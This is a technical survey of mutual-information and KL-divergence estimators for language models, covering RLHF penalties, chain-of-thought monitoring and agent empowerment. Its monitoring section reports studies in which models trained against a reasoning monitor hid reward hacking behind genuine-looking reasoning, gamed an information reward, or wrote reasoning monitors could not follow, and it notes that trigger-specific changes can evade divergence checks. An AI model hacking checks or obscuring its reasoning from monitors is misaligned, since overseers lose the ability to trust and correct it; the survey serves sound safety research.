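In the most surprising positive result, Abdelaleem and colleagues recovered 4 bits (2.8 nats) of mutual information from only 256 pairs of 500-dimensional variables. Two fixed random networks had generated the 500 numbers on each side from ten hidden variables.

The observed dimension mattered very little, except that when the random networks produced only ten numbers instead of 500, every estimator fell short, even with unlimited data. Abdelaleem and colleagues explain that the networks flatten some of their inputs, and that with 500 outputs, one can preserve what another loses. Part of the shortfall may not be an error, since a transformation that destroys information also lowers the true value.

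What did matter was the number of hidden dimensions. With the total fixed at 4 bits, ten hidden pairs have a correlation of about 0.65 each, 100 pairs have 0.23, and 500 pairs have 0.11. Weak correlations are hard to see among the accidental ones that appear in any finite sample. If there are K hidden dimensions and N samples, the strongest accidental correlation has a square of the order of K/N, while the true squared correlation is of the order of I/K. The true one stands out only if

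N ≳ K²/I

up to a constant factor. For I = 2.8 nats this gives about 36 samples for K = 10, 3,600 for K = 100 and 90,000 for K = 500. Passing this threshold makes the dependence detectable, but an accurate value can take far more. With 100 hidden dimensions, about 100,000 samples still recovered only part of the 4 bits.

The critic compresses x and y into shorter lists of numbers before comparing them. These lists must also have at least as many entries as there are hidden dimensions, or the critic loses some of the information.

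The theorem of McAllester and Stratos does not rule out an estimate of 2.8 nats, because the ceiling on certified lower bounds from 256 samples is 16.1 nats. These results are harder to reconcile with the difficulty of estimation in high dimensions. A method that only divided each of the 1,000 observed dimensions into two halves would have about 10³⁰¹ cells to fill.

A low hidden dimension alone does not remove this conflict, because splitting each of the 20 hidden dimensions in half still gives about a million cells, far more than 256 samples can fill. The test works because the hidden relationship is also simple. Each hidden variable on one side has a plain correlation with its partner on the other. The threshold formula also relies on this simplicity. Abdelaleem and colleagues derive the formula for normally distributed hidden variables and say that formal guarantees for other cases remain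 an open problem.

The method would fail in some easily constructed cases with few hidden dimensions. For example, X could be one of a million code words and Y its translation in a secret, randomly compiled codebook. This case has only one hidden variable, and X and Y share 13.8 nats of mutual information. But 256 examples reveal almost nothing about the rest of the codebook, so a critic would score close to zero on new pairs.

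The successes at large values have a similar explanation. McAllester and Stratos's 106 nats was 0.8 nats per dimension, and MINDE's 128 nats was 2 nats per dimension. In the INFO-SEDD test, longer sequences carried more information in total but no more per position. When each dimension or position carries so little information, every record gives an example of each weak dependence, and a model can learn these dependences one by one. When Foresti and colleagues put up to 10 nats into one to three dimensions, every estimator levelled off. In both theory and experiment, therefore, estimating large values requires either exponentially many samples or a structure that the estimator can exploit.

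### Signs that an estimate should not be trusted

The number of hidden dimensions in real data is unknown, so Abdelaleem and colleagues propose checks that use only the data. They liken their rule of stopping where the held-out estimate peaks to kernel density estimation, which turns data points into a smooth distribution, when the amount of smoothing is chosen to best predict held-out data. A critic captures only coarse patterns early in training and, if trained for too long, fits patterns that exist only in the sample. The held-out peak marks the finest detail that the data support.

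The procedure then repeats the estimate with larger and larger critics until the result stops rising. It also repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, down to tenths, and the scatter between subsets of equal size gives an error bar. The procedure reports failure unless the estimates lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of subsets.

On 16,384 pairs of distorted MNIST digits, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of 3.32 bits. The line bent at four subsets, which suggests that fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give too low a value. On the spiral tasks from *Beyond Normal*, the checks indicated that the standard critic was too small, and a wider one did much better.

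Two other warning signs are easy to check. If the InfoNCE estimate is close to the logarithm of the batch size, the true value is probably higher. If InfoNCE and SMILE differ substantially, the information is probably large or the estimates noisy, and at least one estimate is wrong. For such cases, Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend a version of SMILE whose critic adds noise to its compressed lists, which makes it harder for the critic to memorise individual pairs. This version stayed accurate at 8 bits, where ordinary SMILE's estimate was too high.

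Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be wrong even when the line looks straight, if the critic cannot represent the relationship. For example, a critic that misses the secret codebook entirely would return values near zero for every subset, and these also lie on a straight line. The checks are therefore better at detecting a shortage of data than a dependence that the critic cannot represent.

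The procedure could also overestimate the information, because it computes the estimate on the same data used to train the critic. In the published experiments, it never significantly exceeded the true value. An auditor can check for overestimation on new data by shuffling the pairs and repeating the whole procedure, including the training, to see what estimate it gives when the true value is zero.

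Abdelaleem and colleagues' results on photographs are harder to interpret because the true information content is uncertain. For pairs of noisy images from the same one of 100 classes, the estimate levelled off at about 4 bits, although perfectly distinct classes would give 6.6. They attribute the gap to similar-looking classes. But for this estimate they first compressed the images with a fixed, pretrained network, and compression can only lose information, so the photographs themselves may share more than 4 bits.

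### What the tests leave open for text

Some benchmarks include text for which the true mutual information is known. Ryu and colleagues tested their modified InfoNCE on normal variables, MNIST digits and embeddings of film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits. Its estimates were closer to the true values than those of the other estimators in all three settings, even above 6 bits, the ceiling of ordinary InfoNCE with batches of 64. But the reviews in each pair were related only through their class labels, so the stated true value is correct only if the labels are easy to read off and the texts share nothing else. A good result shows that an estimator can detect a label in an embedding, which is much simpler than detecting whether particular reasoning led to a particular answer.

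The true amount of information shared by naturally related texts is unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. In both cases, shuffled pairs gave estimates close to zero, which is the correct value for them. This supports the claim that the articles are related, but it doesn't show whether the true figure for them is 60 bits or 240.

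The INFO-SEDD study used a more informative check, pairing machine-written summaries with their source documents and then replacing a fraction of the documents with random ones. If the original pairs have I nats of mutual information and a fraction r of them remain, the mixture must have between rI − ln 2 and rI nats. The estimate should therefore fall almost in proportion to r. INFO-SEDD followed this pattern more closely than its competitors. However, an estimator that always returned half the true value would also pass.

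Foresti and colleagues used published figures for the entropy of English to calculate that a typical summary contains 256 to 303 nats. This is a rough guide to the information a summary shares with its document, because it assumes that machine summaries are as unpredictable as ordinary English and that the document completely determines the summary.

On the output of 15 summarising systems, one version of INFO-SEDD gave estimates between about 400 and 800 nats, and another gave estimates between about 250 and 425. Both sets of estimates correlated with human ratings of how faithful the summaries were to their sources, at 0.74 and 0.55. With only 15 systems, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.83. The estimates may therefore help to rank the systems, but the two versions disagree too much for either to serve as a measurement in nats without further evidence.

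## Divergence from a reference model

Measuring how far training has moved a language model is easier than measuring mutual information, because a developer who has both versions of the model can compute the probability each assigns to any text. Let p be the trained model and q its reference model. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] over texts y generated by p. The developer can estimate it by averaging the exact log ratios over a sample of these texts, so the limits on estimating KL from samples alone do not apply.

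### What the number is for

RLHF and related methods train a model to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(p‖q)

where λ is the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain that this penalty is there to keep the model's language from drifting, to preserve its earlier skills, and to prevent over-optimisation, in which the model finds outputs that score well without being what people want.

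Developers also compare training methods by plotting reward against divergence and prefer the method that gains more reward at the same divergence. Amini and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use the same quantity to measure how strongly a prompt changes what a model writes.

### Three estimators

The plain Monte Carlo estimator averages the log ratio over M texts drawn from p. It is unbiased, and the number of texts required depends on how much the log ratios vary. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives an approximation for this variance: when two models are close, it is about twice the KL divergence. The standard error is then about √(2·KL/M), so for a given M, the relative error grows as the divergence shrinks. A standard error of 10% of the divergence requires about 400 texts if the divergence is 0.5 nats, and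 about 40,000 if it is 0.005 nats.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed adding a term that averages zero and cancels some of the noise, which statisticians call a control variate:

average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] + q(y)/p(y) − 1

The ratio q/p averages 1 over texts from p if p can produce every text that q can. The added part therefore introduces no bias. The result is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1. Schulman tested the formula on two normal distributions with a divergence of 0.005 nats, and the standard deviation of a single draw fell from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats the improvement was much smaller, from 2 times to 1.7 times.

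Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance between the log ratio and the added term is −[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]. The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, J. The variance of Schulman's estimator is therefore

[Var(ln p/q) + Var(q/p) − 2J] / M

The variance is lower than the plain estimator's only if Var(q/p) is less than 2J. When the trained model rarely generates texts that the reference model generates often, q/p is very large for those texts and its variance can far exceed 2J.

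Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses the fact that language models write one token at a time. At each position in a sampled text, both models have a probability for every possible next token, so the KL divergence between these two next-token distributions is a finite sum. The estimator adds these sums over the positions in the text:

average of Σₜ KL( p(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Rao–Blackwellization replaces a random quantity with its exact average, given what has come before. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative. It takes little extra computation because the models already calculate all the next-token probabilities. However, it requires access to all of them, while the plain estimator needs only the probability of the chosen token. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes the same calculation in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger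 one.

This estimator can also give a certified upper bound on the divergence, whereas samples alone cannot give a useful one. Suppose that texts have at most 20 tokens and that the reference model's predictions include a 1% share of uniform guessing, as in the earlier cross-entropy example. The sum for each text then lies between 0 and 308 nats. With 10,000 texts, the true divergence is at most 4.7 nats above the average, at 99% confidence.

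### Two unbiased estimators that almost never agree

Suppose a reference model gives a rude reply 1% of the time, and training reduces this to one in a million. If each reply counts as either rude or polite, the probability of a rude reply is p = 10⁻⁶ for the trained model and q = 0.01 for the reference model. The true KL(p‖q) is 0.0100 nats.

| | Polite reply | Rude reply | Average under p |
|---|---|---|---|
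| Probability under p | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | |
| Plain estimator | 0.0100 | −9.21 | 0.0100 |
| Schulman's estimator | 0.00005 | 9,990 | 0.0100 |

In 99.9% of samples of a thousand replies from the trained model, every reply will be polite. The plain estimate is then 0.0100, which is right, and Schulman's is 0.00005, about 200 times too small. If one rude reply appears, Schulman's estimate jumps to about 10 nats, a thousand times too large. These rare jumps make it correct on average. Reducing the standard error of Schulman's estimate to 0.001 would take about 100 million replies, compared with 85 for the plain estimator.

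Every polite reply produces the same value, so an error bar computed from a sample of only polite replies would have zero width and would not reveal the error. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator gives 0.0100 every time, because with a single decision it computes the divergence exactly.

If training had removed rude replies entirely, Schulman's estimator would be biased as well. The average of q/p over the trained model's replies would be 0.99 instead of 1, and the estimator would return 0.00005 no matter how many replies the developer collected.

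### The GPT-2 experiment

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in a version that had already learned to write film reviews. They used DPO to make its reviews more positive. Then they took the first 2 to 8 tokens of 512 real reviews as prompts and had the trained model write 4,000 continuations of each. The table gives the average estimate over all the prompts, in nats, with its standard deviation:

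| Estimator | One text per prompt | Ten texts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Schulman's, with the added term scaled to minimise variance | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Schulman's estimator was by far the least reliable, and scaling its added term only made it as reliable as the plain one. Amini and colleagues attribute the high variance to negative reviews, which the reference model often writes and the trained model hardly ever does. They attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical problems in computing q/p. The rude-reply example suggests another possible cause, which is that even two million texts missed many of those negative reviews. That would pull the average of q/p below its expected value of 1, and an estimate 0.48 nats too low implies an average of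 about 0.52.

The table averages over 512 prompts, so the estimates look more precise than they are for any one prompt. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. For a single text, they reported standard deviations of 3.32 nats for the plain estimator, 2.05 for the Rao–Blackwellized one and 35.67 for Schulman's.

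Amini and colleagues also used the plain and Rao–Blackwellized methods inside RLHF, in five training runs each. Reward and divergence varied widely between runs with the plain method but were consistent with the Rao–Blackwellized one. They also trained 18 more models with each method, at different penalty strengths. The Rao–Blackwellized method produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats.

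### Why the better estimator is not always better

Amini and colleagues state a theorem that the Rao–Blackwellized estimator never has a higher variance than the plain one. Re and colleagues disprove it with two models that write two-token texts:

| Text | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| a x | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b x | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b z | 0 | 1/2 |

Both texts that p can generate have a log ratio of ln 2, so the plain estimator always returns the true value, 0.693 nats. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator returns 0.144 when the text starts with "a" and 1.242 when it starts with "b". It is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.549.

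The theorem's proof treats the positions in a text as independent, but in the example they are not. A text starting with "b" has a log ratio of −0.405 at the first position and +1.099 at the second, while one starting with "a" has +0.693 and then zero. The plain estimator adds the two log ratios, so these differences cancel. Averaging over the first token removes the variation at the first position but leaves the variation at the second, which then no longer cancels.

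Such cases are uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues compared the two estimators on 4,096 combinations of prompt and model pair, and the plain estimator had the lower variance in 1.5% of them. The share was 12.3% for Tülu-3, an openly released chat model. Rao–Blackwellization reduced the variance by only 14% for GPT-2 with texts of up to 256 tokens, but by 89% to 94% between successive training rounds of Gemma-2, an open model from Google. The reduction for Gemma-2 is equivalent to taking 9 to 17 times as many samples. The method therefore helps most when the models are close, which is also where the plain estimator's relative error is largest.

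Re and colleagues suggest combining the two estimators with a weight chosen to minimise variance. With the ideal weight, the combination is never worse than the plain estimator. In the GPT-2 test, it lowered the standard deviation for a single text from 2.05 to 1.90. Choosing the weight on one part of the data and applying it to another keeps the result unbiased.

### Accurate values and wrong gradients

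Training does not use the divergence itself. It uses the gradient, which describes how the divergence would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. Shah and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the value can give a biased gradient, depending on where developers put it in the training code. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with four set-ups:

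| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Subtracted from the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| Plain | Added to the loss | Biased | Unstable |
| Schulman's | Subtracted from the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| Schulman's | Added to the loss | Biased | Stable |

Changing the model's parameters affects the divergence by changing both the log ratio of each text and which texts the model generates. The gradient of an estimate added to the loss captures only the first effect. With the plain estimator, this gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that with Schulman's estimator, it is instead the gradient of the opposite divergence, from the reference model to the trained one, at each token. That may explain why training with this estimator was still stable. Training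 with the unbiased gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material.

*EMA Policy Gradient* also describes the reverse case, where half the squared log ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence but gives the correct gradient at each token when added to the loss. A developer may therefore need one formula for training and another for reporting how far the model has moved from the reference model.

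### Reward gain and the Jeffreys divergence

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact relation between the reward that ideal training gains and the distance the model moves. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y, and define

p*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/λ) over the reference model's responses. This model raises the probability of high-reward responses and lowers that of the others. For any model p, the training objective equals λ ln Z − λ KL(p‖p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest, at zero, when p = p*. So p* is the best possible result of training.

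Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = λ ln[p*(y)/q(y)] + λ ln Z

Averaging this over responses from p* gives λ KL(p*‖q) + λ ln Z. Averaging it over responses from q gives −λ KL(q‖p*) + λ ln Z. The gain in reward is the difference between them:

gain = λ [KL(p*‖q) + KL(q‖p*)] = λJ

The rude-reply example shows how unequal the two halves can be. With λ = 0.1, reducing rude replies from 1% to one in a million is optimal if a rude reply earns 0.922 less reward than a polite one. The average gain is 0.922 × 0.01, or 0.0092, which equals 0.1 times the sum of the two divergences, 0.0100 and 0.0822 nats. The second divergence accounts for 89% of the gain, although developers usually report only the first.

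A developer can estimate the first half from the trained model's texts with any of the estimators above. For the second half, the developer samples texts from the reference model instead and averages ln[q(y)/p(y)]. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) takes this approach, sampling from a base model and running each text through the changed model once to obtain its probabilities.

This average is also unbiased, but it is noisier when the trained model has almost stopped doing something. In the example, the standard deviation of a single draw is 0.92 nats, about 100 times that of the plain estimator for the first half. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 8,400 replies from the reference model. Reusing the trained model's replies to save effort would fail. Schulman's formula for doing so returns 0.00005 instead of 0.0822 when all the sampled replies are polite.

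Monteiro Paes and colleagues also estimate the gain and the first half before training. They draw n responses from the reference model and weight each in proportion to e^(r/λ), with the weights scaled to sum to 1. The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the ordinary average. In their tests, fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were typically enough, but small values of λ needed more because a few high-reward responses then have most of the total weight.

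Their formula for KL(p*‖q) simplifies to ln n minus the entropy of the weights, so the estimate cannot exceed ln n. They used 10,000 responses per prompt for their main results, which limits the estimate to 9.2 nats. The limit arises because the sample contains too few of the responses that a strongly changed model would give. InfoNCE has the same kind of limit for a similar reason. Once training is finished, sampling the trained model directly avoids the problem.

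### What a small divergence can hide

An estimate is based only on the prompts in the sample, so it can miss changes that appear on rare prompts. Suppose training has greatly changed a model's behavior, but only on prompts that contain a certain phrase, where the divergence is 50 nats. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the phrase, the average divergence is 0.005 nats. A random set of 512 prompts has a 5% chance of including at least one such prompt, and sampling more responses to the same prompts does not raise that chance. Error bars that reflect only the variation between responses, like those in the GPT-2 table, do not include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

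A sample of responses to a single prompt can also miss rare changes. If training had instead raised the rate of rude replies from one in a million to 1%, KL(p‖q) would be 0.082 nats. A sample of 100 replies would have a 37% chance of containing no rude ones, and the plain estimate would then be −0.010 nats.

Behaviour that the trained model has dropped barely affects KL(p‖q), even when the divergence is measured exactly. If the trained model stops giving a kind of answer that made up a share s of the reference model's output, and otherwise stays the same, the divergence is −ln(1 − s). Losing 1% of the output adds only 0.01 nats, whether it consisted of rude replies or warnings about dangerous drug combinations. KL(q‖p) becomes infinite if the trained model gives such an answer zero probability. A developer who wants to know what training has removed therefore has to sample the reference model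 too.

Reporting the divergence per token can make a large change look small, because 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) considers the average similarity between two responses from the same model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training can change this similarity by at most the square root of the total divergence. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 0.5 for 25-token responses. For responses of 100 tokens or more, the limit is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict the change on a scale from 0 to 1.

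The texts must also come from the distribution the developer means to measure. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a software manual page, warns that Schulman's estimator is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the model whose probabilities the user supplies as the sampling model. Many chat systems exclude unlikely tokens when generating text, and training code often reuses texts from a slightly older version of the model. In both cases, the average log ratio no longer estimates KL(p‖q) unless the developer corrects for the difference.

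### Distance is not direction

With enough prompts and both models' probabilities, a developer can often measure the average divergence to within a few per cent, but even an accurate measurement may not show whether a model is aligned. Suppose the reference model ignores instructions to be brief or detailed and gives both kinds of answer equally often. The divergence, like mutual information, is then the same for a writing assistant that usually follows those instructions and one that does the opposite just as often.

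Models with the same divergence can also earn different rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, with best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to the theoretical maximum reward at every divergence they tested. PPO and GRPO gained only a fraction as much reward at the same divergence.

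Even the exact formula, gain = λJ, measures only the gain in the reward used in training, which is usually a proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from an error in the proxy depends on e^(error/λ). Suppose the proxy overrates one bad response by 0.5. Compared with ideal training on the correct reward, ideal training on the proxy multiplies that response's odds relative to the other responses by 1.6 when λ = 1, and by 148 when λ = 0.1. A weaker penalty (smaller λ) allows a larger divergence and magnifies the effect of the proxy's errors, so a large divergence is a reason to check the model's behaviour.

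A small divergence is reassuring only if the reference model behaved well. A copy of a deceptive model with no further training has a divergence of exactly zero from the original. A moderate divergence also allows large changes in behavior. The 6.76 nats in the GPT-2 experiment would be enough for the trained model to always give a kind of response that the reference model gives once in 860 attempts.

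## Information shared by reasoning, actions and outcomes

Divergence from a reference model measures how far training has moved a model, but not how the parts of its behaviour depend on each other. Some safety methods rely on that dependence. For example, reading a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour only if the reasoning is connected to what the model then does. Mutual information is a natural measure of that connection.

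### What reasoning can tell a monitor

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Let Y be a property of the output that someone wants to detect, such as whether a program solves the task or merely passes the visible tests. A monitor is a model that reads X and Z and predicts Y. Anwar and colleagues define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor minus that of the best prediction from the prompt alone. They prove that

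0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X))

For a given prompt and piece of reasoning, the two accuracies are the highest probabilities in two distributions over Y, one that uses the reasoning and one that does not. The gap between the accuracies is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(2·KL). Averaging over the reasoning turns the KL divergence into the mutual information. The bound can be tightened because a difference in one probability cannot exceed the total variation, which is half the sum. The same argument then gives δ ≤ √(I(Y;Z|X)/2).

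Suppose the writing assistant plans a brief answer in its reasoning half the time and a detailed one half the time, and follows its plan in 80% of cases. A monitor that reads the reasoning can predict the type of answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% from the prompt alone, so the uplift is 0.30. The reasoning and the answer type share 0.193 nats of information. At that value, the published upper bound on the uplift is 0.62 and the tighter one is 0.31.

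Anwar and colleagues also calculate the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy. For a property that is equally likely to be yes or no given the prompt, the minimum is 0.082 nats for 70% accuracy, 0.368 for 90% and 0.637 for 99%.

Estimating I(Y;Z|X) requires labels that show which outputs have the property. To avoid this, Anwar and colleagues estimate I(O;Z|X), the information between reasoning and output. Since Y depends only on the output and the prompt,

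I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

If the left side is zero, so is I(Y;Z|X), and the reasoning cannot help any monitor. Positive information is therefore necessary for uplift, but it is not sufficient, because all of it may be in the last term. Suppose the reasoning only picks one of 16 function names at random, and the program then uses that name. The reasoning and output share ln 16, or 2.77 nats, of information, but the name gives no information about whether the program solves the task.

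Showing that the reasoning is useless to monitors requires an upper bound on I(O;Z|X), and showing that it is useful requires a lower bound on I(Y;Z|X). Anwar and colleagues use an estimator that gives a lower bound on I(O;Z|X), which is not enough to show either.

Real monitors also perform worse than the best possible monitor. Anwar and colleagues attribute this gap to two errors. The monitor may predict the output badly from the reasoning, or it may predict the output well but judge it badly. They expect the second error to dominate for current models.

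### Sixteen pieces of reasoning per prompt

For each prompt x, the model writes K = 16 pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The estimate for output oᵢ is

Îᵢ = ln π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − ln[(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|zₖ,x)]

where π is the model's own probability. The first term scores the output after the reasoning that produced it. The second uses the average over all 16 pieces in place of the unknown probability given the prompt alone.

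In an appendix, Anwar and colleagues identify this formula as InfoNCE with the model's log-probability as the critic. It is therefore, on average, a lower bound on the shared information. It cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, because the formula's average includes the output's own reasoning. If reasoning and output shared 20 nats, K would have to be about 5 × 10⁸ for every prompt to raise the ceiling to that value.

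The average of Îᵢ can also be read as the information between an output and the position, from 1 to 16, of the reasoning that produced it. This explains the ceiling and why the average cannot be negative, although single values can be.

Anwar and colleagues divide each estimate by the length of the output so that the model is not rewarded for longer outputs. The results are therefore in nats per token, and the ceiling falls as length increases, from 0.030 for a program of 92 tokens to 0.006 for one of 500.

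On one set of mathematics problems, the reported averages are as low as −0.160, with a standard deviation of 0.019 between training runs. The samples and the probabilities may have come from slightly different distributions, because training sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and a separate server calculated the probabilities. This is a likelier cause of the negative averages than dividing by output length, which cannot make the average negative because each output's expected contribution is nonnegative before the division. Whatever the cause, these figures are not valid estimates of mutual information.

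### An upper bound from the same probabilities

The upper bound of Poole and colleagues leaves the output's own reasoning out of the average:

Uᵢ = ln π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − ln[(1/15) Σₖ≠ᵢ π(oᵢ|zₖ,x)]

The other 15 pieces are independent of oᵢ, so the average probability of oᵢ given each of them is an unbiased estimate of its probability given the prompt. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so subtracting it makes Uᵢ too high on average, which gives an upper bound. The calculation needs no new samples, because the 16 × 16 table of probabilities already contains every term.

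For a single output, the two values are linked by

Îᵢ = ln 16 − ln(1 + 15e^(−Uᵢ))

Îᵢ is 0.09 nats when Uᵢ is 0.1 and 0.90 when Uᵢ is 1, but only 2.68 when Uᵢ is 5 and 2.77 when Uᵢ is 20. A small gap between the averages of Uᵢ and Îᵢ means that 16 samples are enough to estimate the information closely. A large gap means that many outputs would be very improbable after any of the other reasoning, so the true value could be anywhere between the bounds, and only more samples can narrow the range.

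The upper bound can also support the claim that reasoning and output share little information, which samples alone cannot do. Suppose the output is one of four options, and the model always gives each option a probability of at least 0.001. Uᵢ then lies between −6.9 and 6.9 nats. If its average over 10,000 independent prompts is 0.02, the information is at most 0.23 nats at 99% confidence. By the tighter bound above, the uplift is then at most 0.34. Uᵢ has a much wider range for long outputs, so they need far more prompts. The guarantee fails if the samples and probabilities come from different distributions.

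### A useful reward but a poor gauge

Anwar and colleagues designed the estimate as a training reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks whose automatic checks had a known flaw: writing code, answering mathematics questions, and translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. A model could score well by exploiting the flaw, which they call hacking. Some runs also rewarded the model when a monitor found no sign of hacking in its reasoning, and some added the information estimate as a third reward. The table gives the final information estimate, in nats per token, and the monitor's accuracy:

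| Training reward | Code | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed check | 0.002; 92% | −0.116; 32% | 0.019; 16% |
| Flawed check and monitor | 0.004; 28% | −0.160; 6% | 0.023; 1% |
| Flawed check, monitor and information | 0.030; 89% | 0.069; 94% | 0.059; 51% |
| Correct check | 0.015; 92% | −0.011; 90% | 0.019; 79% |

Rewarding models for the monitor's approval taught them to write reasoning that looked genuine while they continued to hack. In mathematics and Lean, reasoning became misleading even without that reward. Adding the information reward cut hacking from 72% to 12% of outputs in code, from 97% to 1% in mathematics and from 98% to 26% in Lean.

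The reward only has to be higher for the better of the 16 attempts at the same prompt. In the code task, it stopped increasing once the estimate reached 0.025 nats per token. Anwar and colleagues had to adjust the reward's scale for different models. The estimates for one DeepSeek model were almost a hundred times smaller than those for Qwen, so the same threshold cannot work for both.

The Lean column shows that the estimate is a poor gauge of how well monitoring works. Training with the flawed check and with the correct check both gave 0.019, but the monitor was right 16% of the time in one case and 79% in the other. In the code task, the lowest estimate came with one of the highest accuracies. Part of the reason is that accuracy doesn't measure uplift, which is how much reading the reasoning improves the monitor's answers. With the flawed check alone, 96% of the programs were hacks, so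 a monitor that ignored the reasoning and always answered "hack" would have been right 96% of the time, compared with 92% for the actual monitor.

Within a single training run, the estimate can still be a useful warning. When models trained against the monitor, the rank correlation over time between the estimate and the monitor's accuracy was 0.93 for code, 0.87 for mathematics and −0.10 for Lean. The high correlations for code and mathematics are weaker evidence than they seem, because two quantities that both decline during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

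The estimate can also rise without the reasoning becoming more useful, for example when the model copies its output into its reasoning. In Lean, the full output appeared in the reasoning in 53% of cases with the information reward, and never with the correct check alone. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy barely changed. They interpret the copies as drafts, because the model often wrote a candidate statement before its final one.

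In a separate test, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, was told that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of responses that repeated the answer at least twice in the reasoning rose from 4% to 55%, and the average estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. A judge model found deliberate gaming in about 1% of responses.

More seriously, the formula uses the model's own probabilities, so it counts information that only the model can decode. In an arithmetic experiment with a smaller model, the highest estimate came from a run whose reasoning the monitor could not follow. The model in that run also became much worse at the task. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's. InfoNCE gives a lower bound for any critic, so the result would still be a lower bound on average. It would also be low when the monitor could not use the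 reasoning. If labels are available, measuring the uplift directly is simpler.

### Empowerment

In the original definition from 2005, an agent's empowerment, or influence on its surroundings, is the largest amount of information that its actions could carry about what it later observes, under the best possible way of choosing actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* instead measures what it calls effective empowerment, which depends on the actions the agent actually takes:

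E = average over states s of I(A;S*|S = s)

A is the action taken in state s, and S* is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely.

The two definitions can give very different values. Suppose an agent faces two doors that lead to different rooms. If it picks a door at random, its effective empowerment is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it always picks the left door, its effective empowerment is zero, although it could go through either. Under the original definition, its empowerment is 0.693 nats in both cases. A low effective value may therefore reflect consistent behavior rather than a lack of power.

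Mutual information between an action and a later state can also be positive when the action has no influence on that state. Suppose an agent presses a disconnected button exactly when its instructions will later send it left. The press then predicts the agent's later position but does not affect it. Something similar could happen in the paper's grid game, where the agent's instructions state its goal but the recorded observations do not. An action can reveal the goal, which also affects later states through later actions.

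The paper's estimator, EELMA, converts the text of observations and actions into short lists of numbers and trains two critics with InfoNCE. One critic, f, scores a later observation o* given the current observation o and action a. The other, g, scores it given o alone. The estimate is

Ê = average of f(o,a,o*) − g(o,o*)

If each critic learned its log ratio exactly, p(o*) would cancel, leaving ln[p(o*|o,a)/p(o*|o)]. The average of this quantity is the effective empowerment.

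However, a critic trained with InfoNCE learns its log ratio only up to an unknown constant, which here can differ for every observation and action. The estimate is therefore biased by the average difference between these constants. The paper states that this bias disappears at the optimum as the number of comparison samples grows to infinity, but InfoNCE leaves the constants undetermined at any batch size. Subtracting the two InfoNCE values instead of the raw scores would remove the constants, but the result would be a difference between two lower bounds, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

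### Tests in small games

The researchers tested EELMA on three versions of a 5 × 5 grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent moves disks between rods. With four disks and three rods, the puzzle has 81 states. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the reference values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

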